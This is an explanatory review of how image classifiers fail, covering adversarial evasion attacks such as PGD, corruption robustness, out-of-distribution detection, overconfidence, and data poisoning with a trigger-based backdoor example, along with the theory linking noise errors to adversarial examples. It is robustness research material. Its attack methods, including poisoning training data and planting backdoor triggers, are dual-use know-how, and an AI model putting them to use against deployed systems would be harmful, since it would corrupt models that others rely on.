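# Evasion attacks and the other ways neural networks fail: random noise, unfamiliar inputs, overconfidence and poisoned training data

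## The failures and how each is measured

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input, meant to make an already trained machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Evasion attacks also work on speech recognition, video and malware detection, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) record in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers still usually test attacks on small photographs, because the networks that classify them take little computation to train and attack.

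Neural networks also fail in other ways. Blur, fog and sensor noise reduce their accuracy even without an attacker. Networks give familiar labels to objects unlike anything in their training data, and they give wrong answers with high confidence. Someone who can tamper with the training data can damage a model before anyone uses it.

People who build a defence against one of these failures tend to test it against only that one. The defence may also reduce the others, have no effect on them or make them worse, and testing has to show which. A defence transfers if it improves the model against a failure other than the one it was designed for. Checking for transfer requires knowing how researchers score each failure, because the scores differ more than their names suggest.

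### One photograph and one classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and keep the other 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the input *x* is a list of 3,072 numbers. These numbers range from 0 to 255 in the image file, and most researchers divide them by 255 to get values from 0 to 1.

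The network turns *x* into ten numbers, one per class, known as logits. A higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function then converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the photograph shows a ship, and the logits are 6 for ship, 3 for airplane, 2 for automobile and 0 for every other class. Softmax gives ship a probability of 0.92, airplane 0.05, automobile 0.02 and each remaining class about 0.002. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, here ship, and that probability, 0.92, is the network's confidence.

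Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce a loss, usually L(θ, *x*, *y*) = −log *p<sub>y</sub>*, where *y* is the correct class. The loss for the ship is about 0.08. It would have been 4.6 if the network had given ship a probability of only 0.01. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which shows how each weight affects the loss, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss over the training set.

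This procedure assumes that training and test inputs come independently from the same distribution, as Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) explain in *Machine Learning Robustness*. When that holds, low average loss on ship photographs is good evidence of how the model will handle the next one. The evidence is much weaker for a photograph of a ship in fog, or one that an attacker has edited.

### Noise and other corruption

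Adding noise to the ship picture means adding a random number to each of its 3,072 values, which makes the picture grainy. The noise isn't chosen to cause an error, and a different random draw would have about the same effect.

Corruption robustness is accuracy on inputs degraded by undirected effects such as noise, blur, fog or compression. The standard test for CIFAR-10 applies a fixed set of corruptions to the test photographs, each at five levels of severity, and averages the results. A common variant, mean corruption error, divides the network's error rate by that of AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline. Ben Braiek and Khomh also give a simpler score, the accuracy on altered images divided by the accuracy on clean ones.

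RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness, lists a conventionally trained WideResNet-28-10, a common type of image network, at 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.46% on corrupted ones. The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy is 0.78, a serious loss, though the network still classifies nearly three in four corrupted images correctly.

### A change chosen to cause an error

An attacker starts from the same clean image of a ship but chooses all 3,072 changes, written together as δ, to make the network wrong. The test is meaningful only if δ is limited by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into uniform gray.

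"Largest" needs a way to measure size, and two norms do most of the work:

- The L-infinity norm (L∞) of δ is the biggest change to any single value.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: square every change, add the squares, take the square root.

The usual limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Each value may move by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If all 3,072 values move by the full 8 steps, the change has an L2 length of about 1.74. The usual L2 limit is 0.5, which an attacker can reach by moving every value about 2.3 steps or by moving a single value through half its range. The L∞ limit keeps the change to each value small but lets it cover the whole picture, while the L2 limit also allows large changes to a few values, so a network that resists attacks under one limit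 may not resist attacks under the other.

Given a budget, the standard way to find a damaging δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. PGD holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows for each of the 3,072 values whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. One step is:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

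Here *x<sup>t</sup>* is the picture after *t* steps and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly α. *S* is the set of permitted changes, and Π moves any value outside the budget back inside it. The method is called "descent" by convention, although the attacker is increasing the loss. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget. In training they take seven steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, with ε = 8; in their hardest test they take 20. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step.

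An evasion attack can change the label while changing each input value very little, because the small changes all push the loss in the same direction. Random noise of the same size pushes the loss up in some places and down in others, so its effects mostly cancel.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every change the attacker's budget allows. It measures the worst case for each image, but nobody can try every δ, so researchers run a particular attack and report the share of images still labelled correctly. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss a change that would fool the network. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack scored 56.1% against the single-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks,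 and lists a network from the same paper at 44.04%.

The conventionally trained WideResNet-28-10, which kept 73.46% accuracy on corrupted images, scores 0.00% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. It mislabeled every test photograph, either from the start or after a change of at most eight steps per value.

### Training on the attack

Adversarial training is the main defence. It trains the network on attacked versions of the training images, and recomputes the attacks as the network changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

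$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

*D* is the distribution of images and labels, and 𝔼 denotes the average over it. The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets, finding the permitted change that does the most harm for a given image and set of weights. The defender solves the minimum outside, finding weights for which even that change does little harm. In practice, each training step runs PGD on every image in a batch and updates the weights using the attacked images in place of the originals.

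This approach might not work, because the inner problem has many local maxima and PGD could easily stop at a poor one, leaving the network exposed to better attacks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, without outliers. They concluded that an attack which uses only gradients is unlikely to find a much higher loss than PGD does. Their evidence comes from experiments on particular networks and is not a proof, but the small drop from 45.8% to 44.04% under AutoAttack fits their conclusion fairly well.

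Training against PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network on clean images to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training. Seven steps of PGD also add seven gradient computations to every batch. Some small networks trained this way learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

The formula also shows that adversarial training accounts only for changes inside *S*. Fog and photographs of something else entirely are outside *S*, so if the training helps with them, that is a side effect.

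### An object of no known class

If we replace the ship with a photograph of a guitar, every label available to the model is wrong, because CIFAR-10 has no class for guitars. The photograph is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one from a source other than the training distribution. Ben Braiek and Khomh distinguish such inputs from shifted ones, which differ a good deal from the training data but stay within the same domain. The ship in fog is a shifted input, since "ship" is still the right answer.

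Softmax cannot indicate that an input belongs to none of the ten classes, because its ten probabilities always add up to 1 and some class always gets the highest. The network should refuse to classify such an input, which requires a detector, a rule that scores every input for familiarity and rejects those below a threshold. The simplest detector uses the network's confidence as the score.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose three familiar photographs get confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.90 and 0.60. The familiar photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.70 against 0.90, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC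 doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare. But it averages over whatever unfamiliar images the tester collected, and a detector that does well on house numbers may do badly on guitars.

### Confidence that the accuracy does not justify

Unlike the other failures, overconfidence is a property of the network's output, and it can accompany any of them. The network might label the grainy ship "airplane" with 0.45 or 0.99 confidence, and it might label the guitar "truck" with either. The label is wrong in every case, but a person or program that acts only on confident answers would discard the answer at 0.45 and act on the one at 0.99.

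Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a network labels 1,000 images with a confidence of 0.9, about 900 of those labels should be right. A common summary measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

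A network can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.6 on every familiar image and 0.5 on every unfamiliar one, and labels 95% of the familiar images correctly. Its AUROC for telling the two groups apart is a perfect 1, but its calibration is poor because its confidence on familiar images is far below its 95% accuracy.

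Evasion attacks can make a network confident in a wrong answer. PGD raises the loss −log *p<sub>y</sub>*, which lowers the probability of the correct class. The ten probabilities still add up to 1, so the total for the other nine must rise. If most of the increase goes to a single class, the network gives the attacked image a wrong label with high confidence.

### Tampering before training

In the last case, data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data so that the trained model fails, and leaves the ship photograph unaltered. The attacker may add examples, alter existing ones or give them false labels. In the clean-label version, the attacker has no control over the labels and can act only through the images.

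Attackers poison training data for very different purposes. Availability poisoning aims to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs in general, so the network may classify the untouched ship as a frog and get many other images wrong too. The measure is accuracy on clean test images, which falls if the attack succeeds. Targeted poisoning aims at a few particular test inputs.

A backdoor is a behaviour, planted by poisoning the training data, that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For instance, the attacker pastes a small yellow square into some training images and labels them all "truck". The trained network still recognises a ship, but labels the same image "truck" when the square is added. Measuring a backdoor requires both the accuracy on clean images and the share of images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. Ordinary testing measures only the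 accuracy on clean images, which the attacker wants to keep high so that nobody investigates.

### Four questions that separate the failures

The standard version of each failure has a different combination of four properties: whether the change is random or chosen by an adversary, whether it happens in training or at test time, whether the score reflects average performance or the worst point, and whether the right response is a label or a refusal to answer.

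| Failure | Random or chosen | Training or test time | Average or worst point | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and corruption | Random or undirected | Test | Average over corruptions and severities | Label |
| Evasion attack | Chosen | Test | Worst point within the budget, for each image | Label |
| OOD input | Undirected | Test | Average over pairs of inputs (AUROC) | Refusal |
| Availability poisoning | Chosen | Training | Average over clean test images | Label |
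| Backdoor | Chosen | Training, plus a trigger at test time | Average over images with the trigger | Label |

Overconfidence has no row, since it can turn up in all of them.

Several of the answers are conventions that researchers have changed. One can ask a system to refuse adversarial examples instead of labelling them. An attacker can also perturb the guitar so that a detector accepts it as familiar, which makes the failure deliberate. The "average" in the poisoning rows may not show the worst case, because the score depends on which poison the tester used, and a better-designed one might do more damage. As with evasion, a defence's score can only fall as attacks improve.

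The difference between averages and worst points, shown in its own column, probably causes the most confusion when comparing failures, because both kinds of result are called "robustness". A network can lose 21 points of accuracy to corruption and all of its accuracy to evasion, as the WideResNet above did, even if the attacker's changes look milder than the fog does.

### Where the terms come from

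The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, covers only failures that involve an attacker, so it leaves out others such as plain inaccuracy. In it, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on classifiers by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal. Evasion happens at deployment and violates integrity, because the model produces the attacker's answers instead of correct ones. Poisoning happens in training. Availability poisoning disrupts the service for everyone, while targeted poisoning and backdoors violate integrity. Vassilev and colleagues add that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. A backdoor is therefore partly an evasion attack, with a perturbation that the attacker has arranged in advance.

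Research on evasion and poisoning predates modern neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004, and poisoning to attacks in 2006 on software that generates signatures for computer worms. In 2013, groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy independently used gradients to construct evasion attacks. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples", while Biggio's group titled its paper *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*.

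Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change, measured in the L2 norm, that would produce a chosen wrong label. Biggio's group worked with classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs, and looked for examples that the classifier would get wrong with maximum confidence. Both formulations are still used. The first gives the distance from each image to the nearest error. PGD follows the second, maximizing the classifier's loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

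### The best defences so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 75.28% in July 2026. The network with that score classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly. After about nine years of work on adversarial training, the best-scoring network still misclassifies roughly a quarter of the images when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 3% of its range.

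The exact record is somewhat uncertain. The 75.28% comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added a filter before each activation function in strong adversarially trained networks. When an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average, which removes small variations an attacker could exploit. This raised the best result on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%. However, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) puts the 73.71% network at the top of the leaderboard. RobustBench has listed a lower figure than AutoAttack's where another evaluation found one, so a stronger attack on MeanSparse would explain the difference. Such an attack is plausible because the filter passes no gradient for the values it replaces, so attacks that follow gradients may miss changes that would work.

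The difference matters little. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% with a different architecture, trained largely on synthetic images and without any such filter. About 75% seems a fair summary of current results.

The right target for accuracy under attack is below 100%, because people also misclassify some attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) took the 2,629 test images that their 73.71% network got wrong under attack and showed them to a few people and to the language model GPT-4. The people and GPT-4 all did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, and the researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid. They estimate average human accuracy at about 90%, close to the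 limit they extrapolate for ever larger networks and better training data. The best networks therefore fall about 15 points short of people. These networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Bunzel puts the best ordinary classifier at 99.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 5.9 points above the network with the record.

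## Random noise and the distance to the nearest adversarial example

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that random noise and evasion attacks expose the same errors in a network, even though an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels most noisy photographs correctly and almost no attacked ones. They reason that if a network mislabels even 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, we should expect to find a mislabelled image very close to the original, even if nothing about the network is strange. If they are right, a defence against either failure should usually help against the other.

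### One set of errors, measured in two ways

A network's error set, *E*, is the set of all inputs it labels wrongly. For CIFAR-10 this is a region in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a photograph. If the network labels the ship photograph, *x*<sub>0</sub>, correctly, its accuracy in noise depends on how much of the cloud of noisy copies around *x*<sub>0</sub> falls inside *E*, while its resistance to attack depends on *d*, the distance from *x*<sub>0</sub> to the nearest point of *E*. Ford and colleagues assume that noise never changes the right answer, so the correct label for a grainy photograph of a ship is still "ship".

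These two quantities aren't necessarily linked. If *E* included a tiny isolated region very close to the photograph, an attacker could use it, but random noise would almost never land in it. Whether errors under random noise predict adversarial examples therefore depends on the shape of *E*.

### The formula for a flat boundary

*E* has its simplest shape when the classifier is linear. The boundary between right and wrong answers is then flat, so *E* is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the boundary.

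Gaussian noise adds to each of the 3,072 values an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With a flat boundary, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because sideways movement never crosses it. That part is also a bell-curve random number with standard deviation σ, however many values the picture has. A noisy copy is an error if this one number exceeds *d*. Writing μ for the error rate in noise, and Φ(*t*) for the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *t*, we get μ = Φ(−*d*/σ). Solving for the distance gives:

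$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The minus sign makes *d* positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

Ford and colleagues work through a case with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, away. The noise has a typical L2 length of σ√*n*, where *n* is the number of values. For CIFAR-10, that is 0.1 × 55.4, or 5.54. So 99% of random changes of that length cause no error, but a change about 24 times shorter can cause one if it is in the right direction. That shorter change is also less than half the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

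If each picture had only three values, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, and an error at a distance of 0.23 would not be surprising. The distance to the error is the same in both cases, but the noise gets longer as the dimension grows, and nearly all of it is perpendicular to the direction of the error.

Ford and colleagues credit the observation about linear models to earlier work, including *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), which proves a result closely related to the formula. For a linear classifier, a change in a single random direction must be about √*n* times the distance to the boundary before the label changes. The paper also considers a partly random attacker, who can choose the worst change but only within a random subspace of *m* dimensions. This attacker needs a change about √(*n*/*m*) times the distance to the boundary.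 If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the factor is 10, so a change that is mostly random can still be small enough to escape notice.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and Fawzi and colleagues proved that similar bounds hold if the curvature is small enough. They measured the ratio on four networks, two small ones for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, a collection of bigger photographs in 1,000 classes. For subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions, the average measured ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the result to Gaussian noise, again for linear classifiers and for those whose boundaries are roughly flat near the input.

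### How closely real networks follow it

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues took each test image and found the σ at which a network mislabels 1% of its noisy copies. For a linear model, the nearest error would be at a distance of 2.33 times that σ from the image. They then used PGD to search for the nearest actual error. On CIFAR-10 they compared an ordinary network, one trained on noisy images with σ up to 0.4, and the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues released. On ImageNet they compared an ordinary network with a noise-trained one.

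Most of the results lie close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departs from it most, and its nearest errors are farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. On average, both adversarial training and training on noise increased the noise level σ that a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Training on noise had the larger effect on σ, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

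The measurements are inexact. PGD finds an error, but a closer one may exist. The search also stopped at a length of 1, so the results don't show how far the adversarially trained network departs from the line. Each plotted point summarises 50 images by their medians, so individual images may fit much less well.

One of the paper's examples, an ImageNet photograph of a panda, shows how much closer an error with a different label can be. With σ = 0.08, the network labels 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", and from that rate the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. PGD aimed at that label found one at 0.189, in decent agreement with the prediction. But an attack that could choose any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted from the rate of poodle errors.

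The clearest exception is Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It resists small changes to every pixel but handles noise worse than an ordinary network does. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it labels 78.2% of the digits correctly, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. In pepper noise, which blacks out random pixels, the figures are 27.5% and 81.4%. This is probably because MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so a network can learn to round each pixel to one or the other. Rounding erases any change too small to cross the threshold but lets through larger changes to a few pixels, so the resulting decision boundary is far from flat.

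### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Ford and colleagues also have a theorem that needs no assumption about the shape of *E*. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s, concerns how quickly a set grows when we add everything near it. For Gaussian noise around *x*<sub>0</sub> and any error set that contains a share μ of the noisy copies:

$$\Pr\big[\,d(x,E)\le r\,\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+r/\sigma\big)$$

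Here *x* is a random noisy copy and *r* is any distance. The two sides are equal for half-spaces, which grow the slowest. Setting *r* to −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before, makes the right-hand side Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of the noisy copies are within that distance of an error. For any network with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the median noisy copy is at most 0.23 from an error.

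The theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error from typical noisy images, not from the clean one. Imagine a network that correctly labels every image within 5.71 of the ship photograph and mislabels every image beyond that. At σ = 0.1, it mislabels about 1% of noisy copies. The median noisy copy lies 5.54 from the photograph and so only about 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean photograph is 5.71 from one, more than ten times the usual perturbation budget. Real networks don't behave like this, but we know that only from measurements by Ford and colleagues and, before them, Fawzi and colleagues. For clean images, the link between errors under noise and vulnerability to attack is an observed pattern with known exceptions.

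Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and found that for all five networks the median distance to an error was already near the maximum the theorem allows. Such networks can hardly become more robust around noisy images unless they make fewer errors in noise. To keep the median noisy image 5.0 away from an error at σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10<sup>−15</sup>. Randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, uses the same geometry to give a guarantee about the input itself.

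### Noise as a test of defences

If real robustness usually brings better accuracy on noisy images, a defence that shows no such gain is suspect. Ford and colleagues applied this test to several published ImageNet defences that alter the image before the network sees it. The alterations included reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, moving pixels around, two ways of removing noise, and random resizing and padding.

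Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2018 that these methods work only by hiding gradients. PGD follows the gradient to search for errors, so a defence that makes the gradient vanish can stop PGD without removing any errors. An attacker who searches another way will still find them. Adding random noise requires no gradient, and in Gaussian noise none of the defences improved on the undefended network, although a network trained on noise did.

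The test is easy to run, because it only involves adding noise and counting mistakes, but it has a short track record. Ford and colleagues applied it to defences that others had already broken, so it confirmed known failures rather than predicting new ones. The MNIST network would also fail it despite resisting small changes. A defence that fails the test is worth attacking harder before anyone trusts it, but the failure alone doesn't show that the defence is fake.

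Ford and colleagues found it hard to eliminate errors on noisy images by training on noise, even noise of a fixed size. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. An ordinary network gets about 95% of clean test images right, so most of the gap is due to the noise. The network learned to handle noise on its training images, but much of that ability did not carry over to new ones.

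The errors are spread across many images. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate in noise of at least one in a thousand. By the linear formula, each of those images has an error within 0.31. For the nearest error to lie beyond the usual budget of 0.5, the error rate would have to be below about 3 in 10 million. So a network could label 99.9% of noisy images correctly and still be far from safe against attack. The connection is weaker for other corruptions, since adversarial training and noise training both lowered accuracy on images with fog or low contrast.

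### Ordinary errors are near the true boundary, adversarial ones are everywhere

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) gives good reason to doubt that mistakes on clean test images produce adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues' title could suggest that they do, because "test error" usually means mistakes on clean test images.

Kindermans and Staats wanted a task in which a program could work out the right answer for any image, so they generated 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curves and trained a network to tell whether each curve crosses itself. The program makes each drawing from a list of 1,200 numbers. By gradually changing those numbers until the curve gained or lost a crossing, they could estimate how far a drawing is from the true boundary between the classes, which nobody can do for images of ships and trucks. They guided this search with a network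 trained on a different family of curves, so that errors in the network under study would not distort the estimate.

The main network trained on 66 million drawings, each seen only once, and labelled 98.75% of new drawings correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases. Of the drawings it got wrong, 53% were within the smallest tested distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all drawings. In many of them, even a person has trouble spotting the crossing.

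PGD then changed the pixels by an L2 length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, and accuracy fell to 12.86%. The newly misclassified drawings were at distances from the true boundary similar to those of ordinary drawings, and many were big, obvious loops that the network now labelled as not crossing.

Kindermans and Staats explain the difference by the manifold, which here means the set of images that the drawing program can produce. Changing pixels directly almost always gives an image outside that set, where the network had no training. They tested this in two ways:

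- They attacked the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels, so that every attacked image was still a genuine drawing, and recomputed the right label each time. The most damaging attack left accuracy at 94.8%.
- They trained a network on drawings with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08, which puts slightly altered images inside the training distribution. Under the pixel attack of length 0.15, accuracy rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary.

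On this account an adversarial example is a kind of out-of-distribution input, although one that still has a right label.

The comparison supports part of each view. Mistakes on clean images don't explain adversarial examples, at least for these curves, because the network made few of them yet was vulnerable almost everywhere. At 120 pixels square, an ordinarily trained network was more accurate on clean drawings, at 99.59%, but easier to attack through the pixels. However, Ford and colleagues' formula uses errors in noise, and noisy drawings are also outside the manifold. The formula gives a reason to expect training on noise to move adversarial examples farther away, and for the curves it did. Kindermans and Staats themselves use the isoperimetric inequality to help explain why PGD still works better than random noise of the same length.

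The manifold explanation is convincing for the curves but much harder to check for photographs, because nobody can say exactly which arrays of pixels count as natural images. Training on noise also protects networks far less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than it did here. Kindermans and Staats had about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet has, all correctly labelled, but the protection still weakened as the drawings grew. At 120 pixels square, an attack with the same average change per pixel left the noise-trained network with 88.52% accuracy. They expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still have adversarial examples, but that noise training would defend against them somewhat better.

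### Concentration of measure, applied to inputs

The isoperimetric inequality concerns the noise around a single photograph. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) applies similar reasoning to the whole distribution of inputs, and then to the distribution of training sets.

A distribution is concentrated if, for any region holding at least half of the probability, nearly everything else is close to that region. The concentration function α(*b*) is the largest share of probability that can lie further than *b* from such a region:

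$$\alpha(b) = 1 - \inf\{\Pr(A_b) : \Pr(A)\ge \tfrac12\}$$

*A* is the region and *A<sub>b</sub>* is the set of all points within *b* of it. Let μ now be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. By the theorem for evasion, if μ > α(*b*<sub>1</sub>), more than half of all inputs are within *b*<sub>1</sub> of an error. If the attacker can move inputs a further distance *b*<sub>2</sub>, at most a share α(*b*<sub>2</sub>) of inputs stays out of reach.

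To prove the first part, suppose at least half of the inputs were further than *b*<sub>1</sub> from every error. By the definition of α, the points within *b*<sub>1</sub> of those inputs have probability at least 1 − α(*b*<sub>1</sub>), which is more than 1 − μ. The errors have probability μ, so the two sets must overlap. Some error is therefore within *b*<sub>1</sub> of one of those inputs, which contradicts the assumption. The second part follows by applying the definition of α again, this time to the inputs within *b*<sub>1</sub> of an error, which the first part shows are at least half of all inputs.

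For Gaussian inputs, α(*b*) is 1 − Φ(*b*/σ), and the theorem gives the familiar distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the result from Gaussians to any concentrated distribution. Many standard distributions are concentrated, including uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres and cubes and, if distance means the number of coordinates changed, any distribution with independent coordinates. If we scale distances so that two random inputs are typically about 1 apart, α(*b*) for these distributions is at most *k*<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−*k*₂*b*²*n*</sup> for some constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>. The budget the attacker needs then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

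The theorem applies to every classifier that makes some errors, whatever its training method. Its conclusion depends on whether the inputs are concentrated, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images are. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, since neighbouring ones tend to match.

Later measurements suggest that images are not concentrated enough for the theorem to explain much. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates concentration from samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in most settings finds a large gap between the robustness the theory allows and what the best networks of the time achieved. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found a wider gap in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They searched for a half-space that contains about 5% of CIFAR-10 images and has as few others as possible within an L∞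 distance of 8/255. The best half-space they found, expanded by that distance, contains only 6.3% of test images, compared with 18.1% for the earlier method.

So a classifier with 5% error could in principle have 93.7% robust accuracy, far above the 75% or so of today's best networks. Prescott and colleagues show only that such an error set exists, and networks might be unable to learn a classifier with that error set. The calculation also ignores what the images depict, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that any realistic limit has to take the labels into account. Still, the theorem does not make today's level of vulnerability inevitable.

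Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that the existence of a robust classifier depends on whether the data occupy regions of very small volume. They also call this property "concentration", although here it helps the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, looked for it in three image collections at several resolutions, and found that the volume of each class shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grows. The estimates are rough because each class had too few photographs, so the researchers added flipped, cropped and filtered copies. But when they put the volumes into a well-known theorem that adversarial examples are inevitable, its lower bound on the chance of finding one was negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for such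 data.

Robustness requires both a small volume and classes that are far enough apart. In a study of 192 networks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the changes needed to fool a network became harder to see as image resolution rose. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The total L2 length of the change still roughly doubled, because the larger image has 39 times as many values. They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

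### The same argument for training sets

For poisoning, Mahloujifar and colleagues treat a whole training set of *m* examples as a point. The distance between two training sets is the number of examples in which they differ. If the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, this space is concentrated no matter what the photographs look like, so the main doubt about the evasion theorem doesn't apply to the poisoning theorem.

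Some training sets produce a network that mislabels our ship, and these play the part of the error set. Let *p* be the chance that a random training set is one of them, and let γ be the failure rate that the attacker will accept. The theorem says that an attacker can make the trained network mislabel the ship with probability at least 1 − γ by replacing at most

$$\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{1}{p\,\gamma}}$$

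examples. The replacements all have correct labels. A companion theorem gives the same bound for general damage. There *p* is the chance that ordinary training yields a network with more than some chosen error rate, and after the attack the chance of a network that meets the standard is at most γ.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If ordinary training produces a model that misclassifies the ship 1% of the time, and the attacker accepts a 1% failure rate, the bound is 679 images, or 1.4% of the training set. If the ship is misclassified once in a million times, the bound rises to only 960 images.

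The theorem makes generous assumptions about the attacker, who sees the entire training set before changing anything, knows the correct label of every possible input, and knows exactly what network the learning algorithm will produce from any data. The basic version also requires a deterministic algorithm, whereas networks usually start from random weights and see the images in random order. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the argument still works for a randomised algorithm if we define the bad outcome by the training data alone, for instance as a training set that leads to a wrong label for the ship at least half the time.

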